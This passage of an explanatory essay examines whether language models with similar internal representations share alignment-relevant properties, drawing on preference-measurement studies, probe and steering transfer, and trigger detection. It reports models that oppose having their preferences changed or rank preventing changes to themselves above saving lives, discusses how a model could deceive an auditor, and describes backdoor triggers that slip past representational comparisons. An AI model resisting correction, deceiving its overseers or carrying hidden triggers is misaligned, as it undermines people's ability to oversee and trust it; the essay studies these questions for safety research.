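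The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The three pesticide models are a small example, since they predict the same consequences but choose different actions. A system with human concepts and great ability could therefore have terrible goals.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a system could have, so it leaves open which goals a particular kind of training is likely to produce. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty without caring about them. But he argues that these concepts are more likely to shape a system's motives if it learns them early, as language models do in pretraining. His argument is compatible with the thesis because it concerns how often training would produce systems with other goals,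 and the thesis only requires that such systems could exist.

Emergent misalignment shows why the likelihoods are hard to judge. The models in those experiments had human moral concepts and behaved well until they were fine-tuned on a narrow task. Human concepts seem to have made both good and bad behavior easy to reach, since people also write about unhelpful and malicious characters.

Carlsmith also thinks that current methods may give AI systems motives that are strange in important ways. He agrees that this would be disastrous if a system pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, but thinks it would be less dangerous if the system followed instructions and refused to seize power, because its motives would only need to produce safe behaviour on the inputs it actually met. Similarly, an image classifier can be useful even though an attacker can fool it. Carlsmith and the LessWrong essay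 therefore disagree less about concepts than they seem to. The mismatch matters most when a system maximises something described by one of its concepts, and less when the concept only helps it decide what not to do.

#### How shared concepts could help deception

A good understanding of people would also help a system deceive them. To persuade an auditor that a false report is true, it has to predict what she already believes, which evidence she will check and what would make her suspicious. The same concepts would help it answer her honestly, so whether it deceives her depends on how it uses them.

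A shared concept of deception could help the auditor too, since she could build a probe for it and look for signs that the model was planning to mislead her. Shared concepts therefore improve the abilities of both sides, but they do not make a model less likely to try to deceive.

### Preferences measured from behaviour

The most direct evidence that models develop similar preferences comes from their choices rather than their representations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each choice is an output of the whole model, so it already includes any effect of the readout.

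They then fitted a utility score to every outcome. The method treats the value of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve, with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$ for outcome $x$. To find how often the model prefers $x$ to $y$, divide the gap between the means by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

The probability is then $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the two means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model prefers $x$ about 84% of the time.

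Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test also had more similar utilities, including across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data cause this similarity, by analogy with the convergence of representations.

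This is good evidence that capable models have similar broad preferences, though it does little to explain why. The study does not test whether models with more similar representations have more similar utilities. It also includes assistants such as GPT-4o, whose developers may have post-trained them towards similar ideals, so either pretraining or post-training could explain the convergence.

Larger models also gave more consistent answers, which could explain some of the apparent convergence. If two models' true utilities correlate at 0.9, but half the variation in each set of measurements is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.45. If noise falls to 5% of the variation, the measured correlation rises to about 0.86, though the underlying agreement has not changed.

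Convergence on the same preferences does not make those preferences good. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They also found that larger models, when rating possible futures, were more opposed to having their own preferences reversed. They note that this does not show that any model actually resists such changes.

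#### Whether the preferences survive a change of task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no task. They used 50 of the outcomes and collected 122,500 choices from each model. The order of the outcomes was broadly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

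The trade-offs between outcomes were less stable than the ranking of outcomes. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure probably exaggerates the typical change, because it compares the two most extreme contexts and a ratio of utilities becomes unstable when the lower one is close to zero. When the researchers fixed one side of the exchange at a large sum of money, the rate for human life still varied by a factor of about 1.9. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, preventing a change to the AI ranked above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, but for none of them in the news, Reddit and neutral settings.

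Trhlik and colleagues conclude that these preferences belong to a model in a context, not to the model alone. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly describes a model's values as a distribution shaped by context and reasoning. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) found that answers to value questionnaires also changed considerably with the prompt, whichever scoring method the researchers used.

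Context also moved different models in the same direction. In a separate test of preferences between countries, all five models leaned more towards poorer countries than average when writing a vlog script, and more towards richer ones when they had no task. This suggests that models share some effects of context on their choices, a form of behavioural convergence that a single set of utilities would not capture.

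#### Whether the preferences are consistent

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences change consistently as an outcome gets better or worse. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, such as from saving a few animals of a threatened species to saving all of them. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes and checked whether the model chose each version at least as often as the one below it. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the ladder comparisons passed.

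Larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning off, the pass rates for GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and the standard model, from smallest to largest, were 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. With reasoning on, they were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size.

The pass rate is a poor measure of how much the difference between one version and the next affects a model's choices. A single small dip in those choices makes a whole ladder fail the test, even though the models' choices mostly rose with desirability and a smooth rising curve fitted them well. But a model whose choices don't respond to the differences between versions passes, because its choices never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, 80.1%, while its average choices barely changed from the bottom of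 the ladders to the top.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether inconsistencies in language models' preferences are random noise. In many models of noisy choice, someone who prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke this rule more often than chance would explain when choosing between moral dilemmas. The paper concludes that the model's inconsistencies have structure, and that several orderings predict model choices better than one.

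That result weakens the simplest account, in which every outcome is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues' method lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 1.1, 1 and 0, and variances of 1, almost 0 and 1. The formula then gives probabilities of 54% for A over B, 84% for B over C and only 78% for A over C. This breaks the rule even though the model has a single ordering, so breaking the rule does not by itself show that a model has several orderings.

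These criticisms mostly concern details. Models agree that nuclear war is worse than losing a dollar, and probably agree on many similar comparisons. Their agreement is much less reliable on close trade-offs between competing values, which many alignment questions involve.

### What is constrained, property by property

The table covers eight properties that alignment researchers would like to know about. For each property, it shows what someone could infer about one model from its representational similarity to another, assuming both learned from broadly similar human text.

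| Property | Do shared representations constrain it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A concept of human values is available | Probably | Predicting people requires it, and Liu and colleagues found similar arrangements of values in two model families. Strong optimisation could still expose differences from human concepts. |
| A monitor carries over to another model | Often, after recalibration | Borrowed probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of a model's own probes. |
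| A steering fix carries over | Partly | Borrowed directions usually push behaviour the right way, but the size of the effect varies. |
| Traits move together in training | Partly | Similar value vectors predict which traits rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.45. |
| The weighting of competing values | No, beyond broad orderings | The weights can differ while the representations match, and Trhlik and colleagues found that exchange rates change with context even within one model. |
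| Refusal thresholds and conditional triggers | No | A threshold can differ while the representation stays the same, and a rare trigger may never appear in the comparison. |
| Honest reporting of what is represented | No | A report is an output, so a model can hold information and state something else. |
| Persistence of goals over long tasks | Unknown | Most of the evidence comes from single answers or short exchanges. |

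Evidence on values and trade-offs bears directly on the first and fifth rows. The verdicts on thresholds, triggers and honest reporting rely more on theory and on studies of related properties.

#### Monitors and steering

Even a monitor that transfers well needs some adjustment for the new model. It needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and AUROC does not measure whether that threshold is suitable. Suppose the alarm sounds at any score above 1, and harmless requests usually score about 0 in the first model. If all scores are 2 points higher in the second model, the monitor will flag nearly everything. Developers can choose a new threshold using labelled cases from the second model, but they cannot determine it from similarity alone.

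A steering fix needs a similar check. If a steering direction taken from one model has half the expected effect in another, a strength that prevented a bad answer in the first model may not prevent it in the second. Increasing the strength can restore the effect but may also cause more side effects, so the safe range has to be measured on the second model.

#### Thresholds and triggers

A conditional trigger makes a model behave differently when a particular input appears. For example, a developer or an attacker could train a model to write safe code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. Suppose that phrase occurs in one of every million ordinary inputs. If researchers used 1,024 ordinary inputs to compare this model with one that has no trigger, there would be about a 0.1% chance that the phrase appeared in any of them. The two models could look almost identical on all other inputs.

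If researchers already know the trigger phrase, they can include it in the comparison, but they could also run the model on it and see what it does. Comparing representations would help more if the trigger left some trace in how the model represents ordinary inputs, but shared concepts don't guarantee that it will.

#### Honest reports

A model's reports are outputs like any other, so representing the truth doesn't guarantee an honest report. In the grid experiment, gpt-oss-20b sometimes walked into a wall that it could correctly report when asked. Conversely, a model's activations could contain the right answer while its words deny it. Wentworth's worry about systems that only look right is a reason to expect this, because raters who can't check an answer may reward a convincing false one.

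Shared representations could still help people check a model's reports. If a probe for truthfulness carries over from a model that developers understand well, they could compare its reading with what the new model writes and investigate the answers where the two disagree. A disagreement would not prove dishonesty, since the probe could be wrong or the model might not use that information.

#### Goals over long tasks

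Long tasks can turn a small difference between models into a large one. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of abandoning its assigned goal at each step and another has a 1% chance, and neither returns to the goal after leaving it. After 500 steps, the first has about a 61% chance of still pursuing the goal, and the second has less than a 1% chance. Yet while both are on task, they would act the same way at about 99% of steps, so a short test would probably miss the difference.

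Liu and colleagues came closest to testing persistence, but they inserted only one reply that conflicted with a model's trained values and did not use long tasks. As a model works, it adds plans, results and mistakes to its own context. Trhlik and colleagues found that context alters preferences, so a model may weigh its options differently later in a task than at the start.

### From a smaller model to a larger one

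Researchers often study small models because they are cheaper to train and easier to examine, and hope that the findings apply to larger ones. The conclusions about concepts, monitors, steering and traits that change together give this hope some support. Lee and colleagues could steer a Llama model with directions from smaller models in the same family, though Chen and colleagues had less consistent results with Gemma models. A finding about how a small model represents a concept is therefore a reasonable starting point for a larger model in the same family, provided that researchers check it there.

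The case for constraining the weighting of values, refusal thresholds and triggers is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed, so a small model's willingness to accept correction may not carry over to a larger one. The GPT-5.4 results show that a trait need not rise or fall steadily with size, so a trend between two small models may not continue in the next larger one.

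Capability may also affect how much a model's preferences depend on its task. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed its choices least between contexts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed them most. The study covered only five models from different developers, so it cannot show that size or ability caused this difference. But if the pattern is general, a small model's consistency across tasks would not justify testing its larger successor in only one.
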